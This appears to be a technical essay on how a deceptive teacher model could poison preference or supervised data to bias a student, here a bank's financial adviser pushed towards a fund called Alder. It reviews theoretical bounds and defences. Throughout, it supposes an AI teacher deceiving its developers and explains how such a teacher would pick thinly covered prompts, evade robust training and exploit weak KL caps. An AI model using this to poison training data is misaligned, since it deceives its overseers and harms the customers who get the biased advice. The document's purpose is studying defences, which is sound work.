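Fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the features of two answers. Liu and Zhu's count therefore applies when there is no existing data, and a teacher needs $\lceil \lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/0.2785 \rceil$ pairs to produce reward weights $\omega^\dagger$. It remains to find how large $\|\omega^\dagger\|$ must be to produce the target policy.

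Without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), the student always gives the answer with the highest reward, so the target has to be a single answer for each prompt. The weights only need to put that answer ahead by a margin $\delta$. Nika and colleagues show that weights of length at most

$$K = \frac{\delta\sqrt{SA}}{s}$$

will do, where $S$ is the number of prompts, $A$ is the number of possible answers to each, and $s$ measures how well the features separate the target's answers from the alternatives. The teacher then needs at most $\lceil \lambda K^2/0.2785 \rceil$ pairs if it starts from nothing. If there are already $n$ pairs, and they alone would give weights $\bar\omega$, the bound becomes

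$$\left\lceil \frac{2n+\lambda}{0.2785}\, K\,(K+\|\bar\omega\|) \right\rceil.$$

For $\lambda = 1$ and $K = 3$, the bound is 33 pairs with no existing data. With 300 existing pairs and $\|\bar\omega\| = 2$, it is about 32,400. The proof covers the worst case, in which the existing data opposes the target as strongly as possible, so the number actually needed may be much lower. If the existing data already favours the target by the margin, the teacher needs no pairs.

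With a KL penalty, the target can be any log-linear policy. For single answers, the bound that Nika and colleagues derive is of order

$$\frac{\beta^2\left(D_{KL}(\pi^\dagger \| \pi_{\text{ref}})-\epsilon'\right)^2}{c^2\,\|\Gamma\|^2} + \frac{n^2}{c^4}.$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is the tolerance, $c$ measures how well the existing pairs cover the feature space, and $\Gamma$ is the average difference in features between the target's answers and the trained student's. The printed theorem has $n$ in the last term, but the proof gives $n^2$. The first term grows with the penalty's strength and the target's divergence from the reference policy, because the teacher must create a larger reward to overcome them.

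A corollary gives a bound that is easier to use. To reach the target exactly, the teacher needs at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2n\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.2785} \right\rceil$$

pairs. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the weights it needs are $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a parameter distance of 10, they have length 1, and four pairs are enough when there is no existing data. Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes the weights ten times as long, and the count rises to 360.

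With a stronger KL penalty, the teacher therefore needs a larger reward to steer the student to the target, but it can still get there. A KL penalty does limit drift when the reward is capped, but in this model only $\lambda$ keeps the reward small, and enough pairs can overcome its effect.

### Pairs needed against DPO

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also have a lower bound, which no teacher can beat however cleverly it writes its pairs. The number of added pairs is at least

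$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2(0.2785)}\left(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2 \right\rceil - n.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the student back towards the reference policy, and the teacher has to balance a pull that grows with the square of the distance. The tolerance $\epsilon'$ lets the student stop short of the target. When there is no existing data, an upper bound has the same form, so the formula is close to the true count.

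Take $\lambda = 1$, a distance of 10 and a tolerance near zero. The first term is then 360. The table compares the lower bound with the general upper bound, which is, again for a tolerance near zero,

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\beta n+\lambda}{2(0.2785)}\,\|\bar\theta-\theta^\dagger\|\left(3\|\theta^\dagger\|+\|\theta_{\text{ref}}\|\right) \right\rceil,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is what the student would learn from the existing data alone. The figures assume that $\beta$ is 0.1, that the reference policy's weights are all zero, and that the existing data leaves the student 10 away from the target.

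| Existing pairs | The teacher needs at least | This many are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 360 |
| 300 | 60 | about 33,400 |
| 400 | no information | about 44,200 |

The middle column gives the teacher's best case, so it doesn't show that existing data helps the teacher. The lower bound subtracts $n$ because the existing pairs might happen to be ones the teacher would have written itself. Any dataset that brings the student to the target must contain at least 360 pairs, whoever wrote them. If 300 useful ones already exist, the teacher has at least 60 left to write, and an existing set of 400 could contain every pair needed. Because the bound assumes this best case, it can't show that existing data protects the student.

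The right-hand column doesn't show it either. Its figures grow with $n$, but they are only upper bounds on the number of pairs needed, and a better attack might use far fewer.

### When existing data protects the student

A formula from the proofs settles more of this than the bounds do. To land exactly on the target, a teacher that can write any pair it likes needs about

$$\frac{1}{0.2785}\left(\lambda\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i}{1+e^{t_i}}\right)$$

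pairs. The number $t_i$ describes how the target treats existing pair $i$. It is $\beta$ times the shift in log-odds, from the reference policy to the target, towards the answer that the pair marks as better. It is positive if the target agrees with the pair, negative if it disagrees, and zero if the change has nothing to do with that choice.

For $\lambda = 1$, a distance of 10 and 300 existing pairs, the count depends on what those pairs are about:

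| The 300 existing pairs | Pairs the teacher must add |
|---|---|
| Favour Alder, as helpfully as possible ($t_i \approx 1.28$) | 60 |
| Have no bearing on the target ($t_i = 0$) | 360 |
| Favour a rival to Alder ($t_i = -1$) | about 1,150 |

An existing pair that agrees with the target reduces the number of pairs the teacher must add by at most one. A pair that disagrees can increase that number by about 2.6 at $t_i = -1$ and 6.3 at $t_i = -2$. The bank's data can therefore protect its adviser, but only where it contradicts the teacher's target. Comparisons of answers about mortgages would leave the number at 360, however many there were.

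The number of preference pairs a teacher needs also depends on how much behaviour it wants to change. When the changes use unrelated features, their squared distances add up, so a teacher that wants a bias on 100 unrelated questions needs about 100 times as many pairs as one that wants an equally strong bias on a single question. By this measure, a narrow target, such as the advice given to new retirees, needs few pairs.

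### Is DPO harder to steer than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues compare the two students using $\kappa$, the lower bound for DPO divided by the upper bound for RLHF. Steering DPO takes at least $\kappa$ times as many pairs as steering RLHF. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to steer relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy.

With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, a distance of 10 and no existing data, steering the student takes four pairs in RLHF and 360 in DPO, so $\kappa$ is about 90. Most of this difference comes from giving both students the same $\lambda$. In RLHF, $\lambda$ penalises the reward weights, which are only $\beta$ times as long as the change in the policy's parameters, whereas in DPO it penalises the change itself. At $\beta = 1$ the two penalties are equal, and $\kappa$ falls to about 1. A developer who multiplied the $\lambda$ in DPO by $\beta^2$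 would make the two students equally easy to steer at any $\beta$.

DPO as developers usually run it has no such $\lambda$ term, so the lower bound is zero and the advantage over RLHF disappears.

Existing data weakens the comparison further, because it lowers the bound for DPO and raises the one for RLHF. In the same example, $\kappa$ drops below 1 at 44 existing pairs and no longer shows that DPO is harder to steer. Beyond 359 pairs it is negative and rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the lower bound can become vacuous, but they consider the condition for avoiding this (a distant target or a small dataset) mild, since in practice a target policy often differs greatly from the reference.

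That defence is doubtful for a deceptive teacher. With 50,000 existing pairs and $\lambda = 1$, the bound is informative only if the target is more than 118 from the reference policy. A teacher might choose a target that far away if it meant to shift the log-odds by 4 on 900 unrelated questions, which gives a distance of 120. If it only wanted to promote Alder, its target would be much closer, and the theory wouldn't favour either method.

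### How much the assumptions matter

The log-linear form is the assumption furthest from practice. It amounts to freezing a language model and training one final layer of weights on top. The loss then has a single lowest point, as Liu and Zhu's proofs require. Fine-tuning usually changes the features too, so an Alder pair might alter how the model represents other funds, or other kinds of advice. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether their attacks are feasible for general policies. How their counts depend on each quantity may still be a useful guide, but the counts themselves are not estimates for a real model.

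The proofs also assume that the attacker fully knows the existing pairs, the reference policy and the training method. But as in ridge regression, a wrong guess about $\lambda$ does little to weaken the attack. Suppose the teacher writes 360 pairs to move the student to a target at distance 10, assuming $\lambda$ is 1 when it is really 2. The student moves about two-thirds of the way to the target. If the student initially recommended Alder half the time and the answers differ by one unit, it now recommends Alder 99.9% of the time, instead of the 99.995% the teacher aimed for.

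The attacker can also produce a pair of answers with any difference in features it chooses. In practice, a teacher would have to find two real texts whose representations differ in the right way. The features in the paper also have length at most 1, so two answers can differ by at most 2. This limit doesn't hinder the teacher at $\beta = 0.1$ and a distance of 10. At $\beta = 0.01$, each pair can push the DPO student only about a third as hard as the formula allows, so the teacher needs about 1,100 pairs instead of 360.

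A teacher that only labels pairs has much less freedom, because someone else writes the answers. It can reverse a preference but can't create a comparison that suits its aim. If none of the pairs mentions Alder, it has little influence over how the student treats Alder. Nika and colleagues leave this label-flipping attack as an open problem. This is a serious gap, because many developers use a teacher to pick the better of two answers.

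Their measure of success averages over prompts, so it can miss rare behaviour. When the bank's teacher changes only the advice to new retirees, the target differs from the original policy by about 0.0002 on their scale. With a tolerance of 0.01, the original adviser already counts as a successful attack, so no pairs are needed.

### Training that tolerates some bad pairs

The students so far treat every pair as equally reliable. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) design an RLHF student without that assumption. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset and then changes the answers, the preferences or both in up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs.

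The student fits the reward model while ignoring the pairs that fit worst. It starts with a trial reward model, keeps the share $1-\varepsilon$ of pairs that this model predicts best, refits on those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. An attacker who can alter the answers could also plant pairs with extreme features, so the student first rescales the features and filters out outliers. For datasets with weaker coverage, Mandal and colleagues also have the student keep a range of plausible reward models and choose a policy that does well under the least favourable of them.

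They measure the damage as the reward the student loses compared with the best policy. How fast it grows depends on how thoroughly the data covers the possible behaviours:

| Coverage of the data | Growth of the loss | Factor at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | roughly $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Bounded "generalised coverage ratio" | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.1 |
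| Low "relative condition number" | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |

The bounds in the two lower rows hold under weaker conditions, which don't require the data to cover everything. To halve the bound on the loss, a developer would have to halve the share of bad pairs under the top row's conditions, but cut it to a sixteenth under the bottom row's. All three bounds also contain factors that grow with the number of features $d$. In the middle row the factor is $d^{3/2}$, while rewards in this model can be no larger than about $\sqrt{d}$. For a single answer and 1,000 features, the middle row's bound is therefore informative only if fewer than about one pair in a million is bad, even ignoring the other constants.

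The method may work better than its guarantee. Suppose the bank has 50,000 honest pairs, a teacher adds 360, and the student discards the worst-fitting 1%, or about 500. If several thousand honest pairs reject answers that promote Alder, a reward model fitted to most of the data will predict the teacher's pairs badly, and the student will discard most of them. But if no honest pair concerns Alder, the model can fit the teacher's pairs without fitting the others any worse. The student will then discard 500 other pairs and keep the teacher's. The theorem excludes this case by assuming good coverage, but a teacher that can choose its target will look for a subject that few honest pairs cover.

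The student also needs a value for $\varepsilon$ before training starts. That is reasonable when outsiders supply a few of the pairs, but a teacher that labels the whole dataset could corrupt all of it. Discarding the pairs that disagree with the majority would then remove whatever honest labels the teacher had left in. Nika and colleagues also mention a robust version of DPO by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), but it was built for noisy preferences. Noise is a poor model of a deceptive teacher, which can put all its wrong labels on the pairs where they have the most effect.

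## Theory: how much harm a given share of bad data can do

Random errors do little damage when there is enough training data. Suppose 500 of the bank's 10,000 examples are about retirees, who ought to buy an index fund, and a careless labeller gets 30% of all labels wrong. About 350 of the 500 still recommend the index fund, so the adviser can follow the majority. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls such errors benign because they affect all examples in the same way. A deceptive teacher that could choose where to make the same 3,000 errors would mislabel all 500 retiree examples and have 2,500 errors left.

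### Malicious noise

In 1985 Valiant proposed a worst-case model of bad data. Each example the student receives is honest with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise an adversary can supply any example, so $\eta$ is the corrupted share. The adversary knows the right rule, the mix of customers and the student's current state, and has unlimited computing power.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that no learner can guarantee an error below $e$ unless

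$$\eta < \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

A learner can therefore guarantee an error below 5% only if the corrupted share of its data is below $0.05/1.05 \approx 4.8\%$, however much data and computing power it has.

A simplified version of the proof uses two worlds that differ only in the right advice for retirees, who are 5% of customers. Retirees should buy the index fund in one world and Alder in the other. The teacher controls 4.76% of the examples and uses them all to give retirees the wrong advice.

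| Out of 10,000 examples | If the index fund is right | If Alder is right |
|---|---|---|
| Honest examples about retirees | 476 for the index fund | 476 for Alder |
| The teacher's examples | 476 for Alder | 476 for the index fund |
| Honest examples about others | 9,048 | 9,048 |

The student sees the same data in both worlds, so whichever fund it chooses for retirees will be wrong for all of them in one world, giving an error of 5%. More data doesn't help, because the evidence for each fund grows equally. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that a student can tolerate slightly more corruption if it may answer at random. If it tosses a coin for each retiree, its error averages 2.5% in either world.

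Just below the limit, the honest examples only slightly outnumber the bad ones, so the student needs a lot of data to detect the difference. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $e/\Delta^2$, where $e$ is the error and $\Delta$ is the gap between the corrupted share and the limit. For an error of 5%, and ignoring constants, this is 500 examples at one percentage point below the limit and 50,000 at a tenth of a point below.

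A teacher that labels the whole dataset is in a stronger position, because it can choose which honest examples to spoil. It can leave an even split by reversing only 2.5% of the data, or 250 of the 500 retiree examples. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) proves that when training picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the data, an adversary with this choice can push the error to $e$ by corrupting a share just over $e/2$. In Valiant's model, where the adversary can't choose which examples to replace, Kearns and Li show that the same kind of training succeeds if the share is below $e/4$ and there is enough data. But finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can take an impractical amount of computing.

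These limits apply to the average error, so a teacher that controls about 1% of the data could still cause the student to give bad advice to every member of a group that makes up 1% of customers.

### Poisoning aimed at one customer

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an adversary that knows which customer is about to ask for advice and replaces a share $\eta$ of the training examples to make that one answer wrong. The student doesn't know who the customer is. Its error is the share of customers for whom such an attack would work. If some rule available to the student fits the honest data perfectly, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to

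$$\eta \cdot d,$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the student's class of rules. A savings cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because it can give any one customer either answer but can't say "yes" to a poorer customer and "no" to a richer one. If the adviser can decide separately for each of 50 types of customer, the dimension is 50.

The teacher can target more customers when the student has to learn more separate decisions. Suppose the bank has a million examples and the teacher can replace 1,000 of them. If the student decides separately for each of 50 customer types, and 49 of them are rare, with about 500 examples each, the teacher can pick a customer of any rare type and relabel every example of that type. The student then has no honest evidence about that customer. The 49 rare types together make up 2.45% of customers, and 499 such types would make up 25%. If the student instead learns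 a single cut-off, every example is evidence about the same number, and only customers close to the cut-off are at risk.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is at most $42\eta d$ and, in the worst case, at least $\eta d/32$ (until that reaches 1%). For $d = 50$ and a corrupted share $\eta$ of 0.01%, the two bounds are 21% and about 0.016%. The theorem shows that the worst-case harm grows in proportion to $\eta d$, but leaves its size uncertain by a factor of more than 1,000. It gives no useful guarantee for a language model, because a large network can fit almost any labelling of a great many examples, which makes $d$ enormous.

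The same share of corrupted data can do much more harm when no rule fits all the honest labels. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that the extra error in this case is of order $\sqrt{\eta d}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $d = 1$ and a corrupted share $\eta$ of 0.01%, this is 1%, compared with 0.01% when some rule fits all the honest labels, ignoring constants.

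This is because close majorities are easy to overturn. If honest advisers split almost evenly between two funds, a few altered examples reverse the majority, and a student that always follows the majority changes its answer completely. Chornomaz and colleagues show that the student has to randomise to reach the best rate. For example, it could raise its chance of recommending Alder smoothly from 0 to 100% as Alder's share of the examples rises from 49% to 51%. Altering 0.01% of the data then moves that chance by only half a percentage point. Their guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the student's random numbers in advance. Preference data often contains close calls, so the square-root rate is probably more relevant for a teacher that picks the better of two answers.

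### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

VC dimension describes a whole class of rules at its worst. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, look instead at how hard a particular question is to learn. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to answer it correctly. They conjecture that a learner given $N$ examples can tolerate at most on the order of

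$$\frac{N}{n}$$

corrupted ones. If the adviser could learn what to tell retirees from 1,000 clean examples, and the bank has a million, the lethal dose is on the order of 1,000 examples, or 0.1% of the data. The conjecture leaves out a constant, so the true figure might be 300 or 3,000. Intuitively, once 1,000 of the million are bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains one bad example on average, and the student can no longer count on a clean lesson.

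Wang and colleagues prove the rule for some simple tasks. One is memorisation, where the student must learn the answers to, say, 1,000 unrelated questions. It needs on the order of 1,000 examples before it is likely to have seen the question it will be tested on. A million examples include about 1,000 on that question, and an adversary that relabels those 1,000 controls the student's answer.

They also give a more general argument. Suppose two possible worlds call for different answers, and the total variation distance between their distributions of examples is $\delta$. A student needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell the worlds apart, and an adversary can make one look like the other by changing about $\delta N$ of $N$ examples. If $\delta = 0.001$ and $N$ is a million, the student needs at least on the order of 1,000 examples, and the adversary needs to change about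 1,000.

The rule is more reliable for questions with clear answers. When honest labels disagree, the argument for it is weaker, because $1/\delta$ examples may be far too few to tell the two worlds apart. Suppose the student must learn whether 50.5% or 49.5% of honest advisers prefer the index fund. The distance between these worlds is 0.01, but detecting such a small lead takes about 10,000 examples instead of 100. With a million examples, the rule gives a lethal dose of around 100. But the adversary would have to reverse about 5,000 labels to erase the lead, so a student that counted all the labels could tolerate far more than 100 bad ones.

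Each dose also applies to a single question. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the harm from attacks meant to cause errors across all questions, because the bad examples that change one answer may have no effect on another. A teacher that wants to promote Alder to retirees, students and small businesses might need a separate dose for each group.

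The results of Hanneke, Chornomaz, Wang and their colleagues apply to the best possible learner. Ordinary fine-tuning trains one model on all the data and has no built-in protection against bad examples, so a much smaller share of bad data may make it fail. Experiments on language models measure that share directly.

### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a training method that can approach the conjectured limit. For the bank's million examples, it could work like this:

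1. A fixed formula assigns each example to one of 1,000 groups, using only the content of that example.
2. The bank trains a separate adviser on each group of about 1,000 examples.
3. When a customer asks a question, all 1,000 advisers vote, and the bank gives the most popular answer.

Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote. One changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If the lead is at least $2r+1$, no set of $r$ changes to the data can alter the answer. Suppose 800 advisers vote for the index fund and 200 for Alder. The lead is 600, so the answer is safe against any 299 changes. (A rewritten example counts as two changes, since the old and new versions may fall in different groups.)

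This number is called a *certificate*, and the bank can compute one for each answer. It holds even if the data is already poisoned, so if the teacher has planted 299 examples, the vote still gives the answer it would have given without them. That answer could still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that the planted examples didn't change it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

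Using 10,000 groups of 100 examples would give ten times as many votes, but if an adviser needs 1,000 examples to learn the task, most of those votes would be close to guesses. The best choice is to make each group just large enough to learn from, which gives about $N/n$ groups. This is why the method can tolerate a number of bad examples of the same order as the lethal dose. Hanneke and colleagues use the same idea to prove their upper bound.

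Learners that need less data therefore make the vote more robust. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to learn, they could do so against only nine. Wang and colleagues later trained each voter on altered copies of its images, which let it learn more from the same data. This doubled the number of bad examples the vote could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

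### Attacks while the student is learning

The certificate assumes that the teacher commits to its bad data before training. A teacher that labels or scores examples during training can watch the student and adjust. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analyse this case for a student that learns by ordinary gradient descent, with no defence. At each step, the attacker replaces the honest label with a blend,

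$$y = (1-a)\,y_{\text{honest}} + a\,y_{\text{target}},$$

and chooses $a$ to bring the student close to its target without changing the labels too much. A cost $C$ sets how much it minds changing them, for example because someone might notice. For a linear student and large batches of data, they prove that under the best attack the student ends up a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+C}$$

of the way from the honest rule to the target.

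Suppose the adviser gives each customer a score and recommends the index fund if the score is positive and Alder if it is negative. The honest score for retirees is +1, and the teacher's target is −1.

| Cost $C$ | Fraction of the way to the target | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1/3 | 75% | −0.5 |

The score changes gradually, but the advice flips all at once when $C$ falls below 1. If the target reverses every answer, the student's accuracy then drops from 100% to zero, and a developer who watched only accuracy would get no warning beforehand. Near the threshold, a small increase in scrutiny could also have a large effect if it made the teacher more reluctant to change labels.

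Small batches help the attacker. At $C = 1$, the attacker moves the student 75% of the way when examples arrive one at a time, because it can choose $a$ to suit each one. It can get the same result with large batches if it sets a separate $a$ for every example, as a teacher that labels examples individually would. An attacker that can alter only some of the labels does much worse. If it alters 10% of them in large batches and doesn't push harder to compensate, the student moves about 9% of the way.

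In simulations with a linear student, an attacker that looked only one step ahead did nearly as well as one that knew all the future data. Margiotta and colleagues also attacked image classifiers, including pretrained networks with a newly trained last layer, and found the same sudden collapse in accuracy.

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose and Lessard (2025) have since developed certificates that account for an attacker that reacts during training. They were motivated by the case of a model that learns continually from the feedback of users who can't be fully trusted, which is close to the position of a student whose teacher scores it throughout training.

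### Certificates for language models

Voting is harder to apply to text, because changing one word can change everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token, and every model then continues from the winning token. They also distinguish between keeping an answer the same and preventing a particular harmful answer. The second can be much easier.

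Suppose 500 models cast 250 votes for the index fund, 240 for bonds and 10 for Alder. The index fund leads by only 10 votes, so its win is certified against four changes to the data. But Alder would have to overtake both of the others to win, which would take more than 150 changes. If the bank is mainly worried about Alder, that is the relevant number.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of choosing software tools into 500 groups, fine-tuned a small language model on each group, and had the models vote on which tool call to make. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the result to a different valid tool call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The main drawback was that a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor,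 up from 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

The guarantees for preference training were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models with DPO on 20 groups of preference pairs. With 20 votes, this type of certificate can cover at most nine changes. Under plain voting, the first token was safe against one change for 86% to 95% of prompts, and against nine changes for 10% to 46%. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning is more secure than DPO, but the two experiments don't establish this because they also differ in task and number of groups.

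Voting can still help when the certificate no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla, so nearly every group must have contained some bad pairs. In the strongest case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% of the time on the vote, probably because only a minority of the 20 models favoured Tesla at any one point. A teacher that steered most of the models could also steer the vote.

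Certificates of this kind come from an unusual training method, and work on protecting ordinary preference training from deliberate attacks is at an earlier stage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that most earlier methods deal with random noise or shifts in the data, and designs versions of DPO for labels reversed by an adversary. It cites the fact that reversing a pair changes that pair's push on the student by a fixed amount, whatever the student has learned so far.

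A limit on the number of bad examples doesn't protect against a teacher that writes all the data, because the teacher can corrupt every group. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, therefore count sources instead of examples. They train a separate model on each source's data and score each token by the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If one model gives "Alder" a probability of 0.30 and two others give it 0.02, its score is 0.02. They then rescale the scores to sum to one and use the rescaled scores to write new training data for a fresh student.

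In their experiments, the student kept skills the sources shared and lost much of the unwanted behaviour that came from a single source, including traits passed on by subliminal learning. The method relies on more sources teaching the wanted skill than teaching any one unwanted trait. If the bank bought data from three vendors using the same teacher model, all three datasets could pass on the same bias towards Alder, and the consensus would keep it.

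## What mixing in trusted data and penalising drift guarantee

A bank that relies on a single teacher has no other vendors to compare it with, but it may have an anchor, such as answers by its own licensed advisers or an earlier model that the teacher never influenced. Mixing the advisers' answers into the training data limits how much probability the teacher can add to an act. Penalising drift from the earlier model limits how many times more likely an act can become. Both limits have short proofs, but they can fail on the prompts a deceptive teacher would choose.

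### The mixture bound

Suppose trusted answers make up a share $a$ of the training data and the teacher's answers make up the rest. Let $p(x)$ be the share of the trusted examples that concern prompt $x$, and $p_T(x)$ the share of the teacher's. Supervised fine-tuning has its lowest loss when the student gives each response the frequency it has in the data for that prompt, so the student learns

$$\pi(y \mid x) = (1-w(x))\,\pi_{\text{trusted}}(y \mid x) + w(x)\,\pi_T(y \mid x),$$

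where the teacher's weight at the prompt is

$$w(x) = \frac{(1-a)\,p_T(x)}{a\,p(x) + (1-a)\,p_T(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the policy behind the teacher's written answers. Subtracting the trusted policy from both sides leaves $w(x)$ times the difference between the two sources, and total variation distance can't exceed 1, so

$$d_{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{trusted}}) = w(x)\, d_{TV}(\pi_T, \pi_{\text{trusted}}) \le w(x).$$

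If the teacher writes 10% of the answers to retirees and always recommends Alder, while the advisers never recommend it, the student recommends Alder to 10% of retirees. The teacher cannot raise that share by wording its answers differently.

This assumes the student samples its answers. If it always gives its likeliest answer, a teacher with a weight of 10% has no effect where the advisers agree. But if 52% of the advisers prefer the index fund and 48% prefer Alder, the teacher can raise Alder's share to 53%, and the student will then recommend it every time.

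### Where the trusted data is thin

The teacher's weight at a particular prompt can be far higher than its share of the whole dataset. Suppose the bank has 90,000 answers from its advisers, 900 of them about retirees. The teacher adds 10,000 answers and devotes 5,000 of them to retirees.

| Customers | Advisers' answers | Teacher's answers | Teacher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | 900 | 5,000 | 85% |
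| Others the advisers covered | 89,100 | 5,000 | 5% |
| A type the advisers never covered | 0 | any number | 100% |

The last row is hypothetical, but a teacher that writes its own prompts can easily create it by including a phrase that no trusted prompt contains. Long conversations have the same problem, because the prompt includes everything said so far and few trusted examples will match it closely.

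However the teacher distributes its examples, its average weight over the advisers' prompts can't exceed its overall share of 10%. Here the average is about 6%, so a bank that tests the student on customers like those in its trusted data will see little wrong.

The bank would need 45,000 adviser answers about retirees, instead of 900, to reduce the teacher's weight on them to 10%. It would be cheaper for the bank to collect the prompts itself, rather than let the teacher choose them, and send a random tenth to the teacher. The teacher's weight would then be about 10% for every common type of customer. That is still a very high probability for an act like emptying a customer's account.

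### A cap on how much likelier an act becomes

A KL penalty works by multiplication, which suits rare acts better. With $r$ now the teacher's score, the student's best policy at each prompt is the same as in RLHF:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line of algebra, which rewrites the student's objective (expected score minus penalty) as

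$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The student can't change the first term, and the second is optimal only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof of this kind and traces the formula through physics, control theory and reinforcement learning. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the formula.

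If every score lies between 0 and $R$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$. The teacher does most to promote an act by giving it the score $R$ and everything else 0. The odds of any act therefore rise by a factor of at most

$$e^{R/\beta}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the same objective as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the score as evidence. The largest likelihood ratio the teacher's scores can supply is then $e^{R/\beta}$, or about 22,000 to 1 when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

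If the reference policy performs an act once in a million answers, the teacher can raise this rate to about 7 in a million at $\beta = 0.5$, 2.2% at $\beta = 0.1$, and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.05$. To keep the act below one in a thousand, the developer needs a $\beta$ of at least about 0.145. Unlike the mixture bound, this cap applies to prompts that no trusted example covers, provided the reference policy behaves well there.

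The cap requires a limit on the score of the whole response. If the teacher gives each of 500 tokens a score between 0 and 1, $R$ is 500 and the cap is useless. The scores in on-policy distillation, $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_s$, have no lower limit, because a teacher can give arbitrarily little probability to the alternatives to its favoured act, so a developer who wants a cap has to clip them. Adding a KL penalty without clipping makes the student's log-odds a weighted average of the teacher's and the reference policy's, with weights 1 and $\beta$. If the reference policy gives an act odds of one to a million and the teacher gives it odds of a million to one, the student performs the act half the time at $\beta = 1$ and almost always at $\beta = 0.1$.

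The cap also fails if the penalty is reversed, as in some recent methods. The usual penalty, $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, weights each change by how often the student now performs the act. The reverse, $D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, weights it by how often the reference policy did, so making a rare act common adds little to the penalty. Raising a very rare act to probability $p$ adds only about $-\ln(1-p)$ nats to the divergence, and when $\beta$ is well below $R$, the student does best at $p \approx 1 - \beta/R$. The table shows how far a teacher can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million act when $R = 1$.

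| $\beta$ | Usual penalty (student from reference) | Reversed penalty (reference from student) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 in a million | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% |

### Allowances in nats

Some developers set a maximum divergence instead of a penalty. An allowance of 1 nat may sound strict, but it lets the one-in-a-million act reach 9.5%, since

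$$0.095 \ln\frac{0.095}{0.000001} + 0.905 \ln 0.905 \approx 1.$$

A drift of 0.1 nats still permits 1.2%, and the worst case at $\beta = 0.1$ has a drift of about 0.19 nats. In the reverse direction, 1 nat permits 63%.

Per-token limits on divergence add up, because the divergence between two policies over a whole response is the expected sum of their divergences at each token. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response can diverge by 5 nats in total, enough to raise the probability of the one-in-a-million act to about 41%. This assumes that the student can distribute the total unevenly across tokens, as it can when the limit applies to the average divergence per token.

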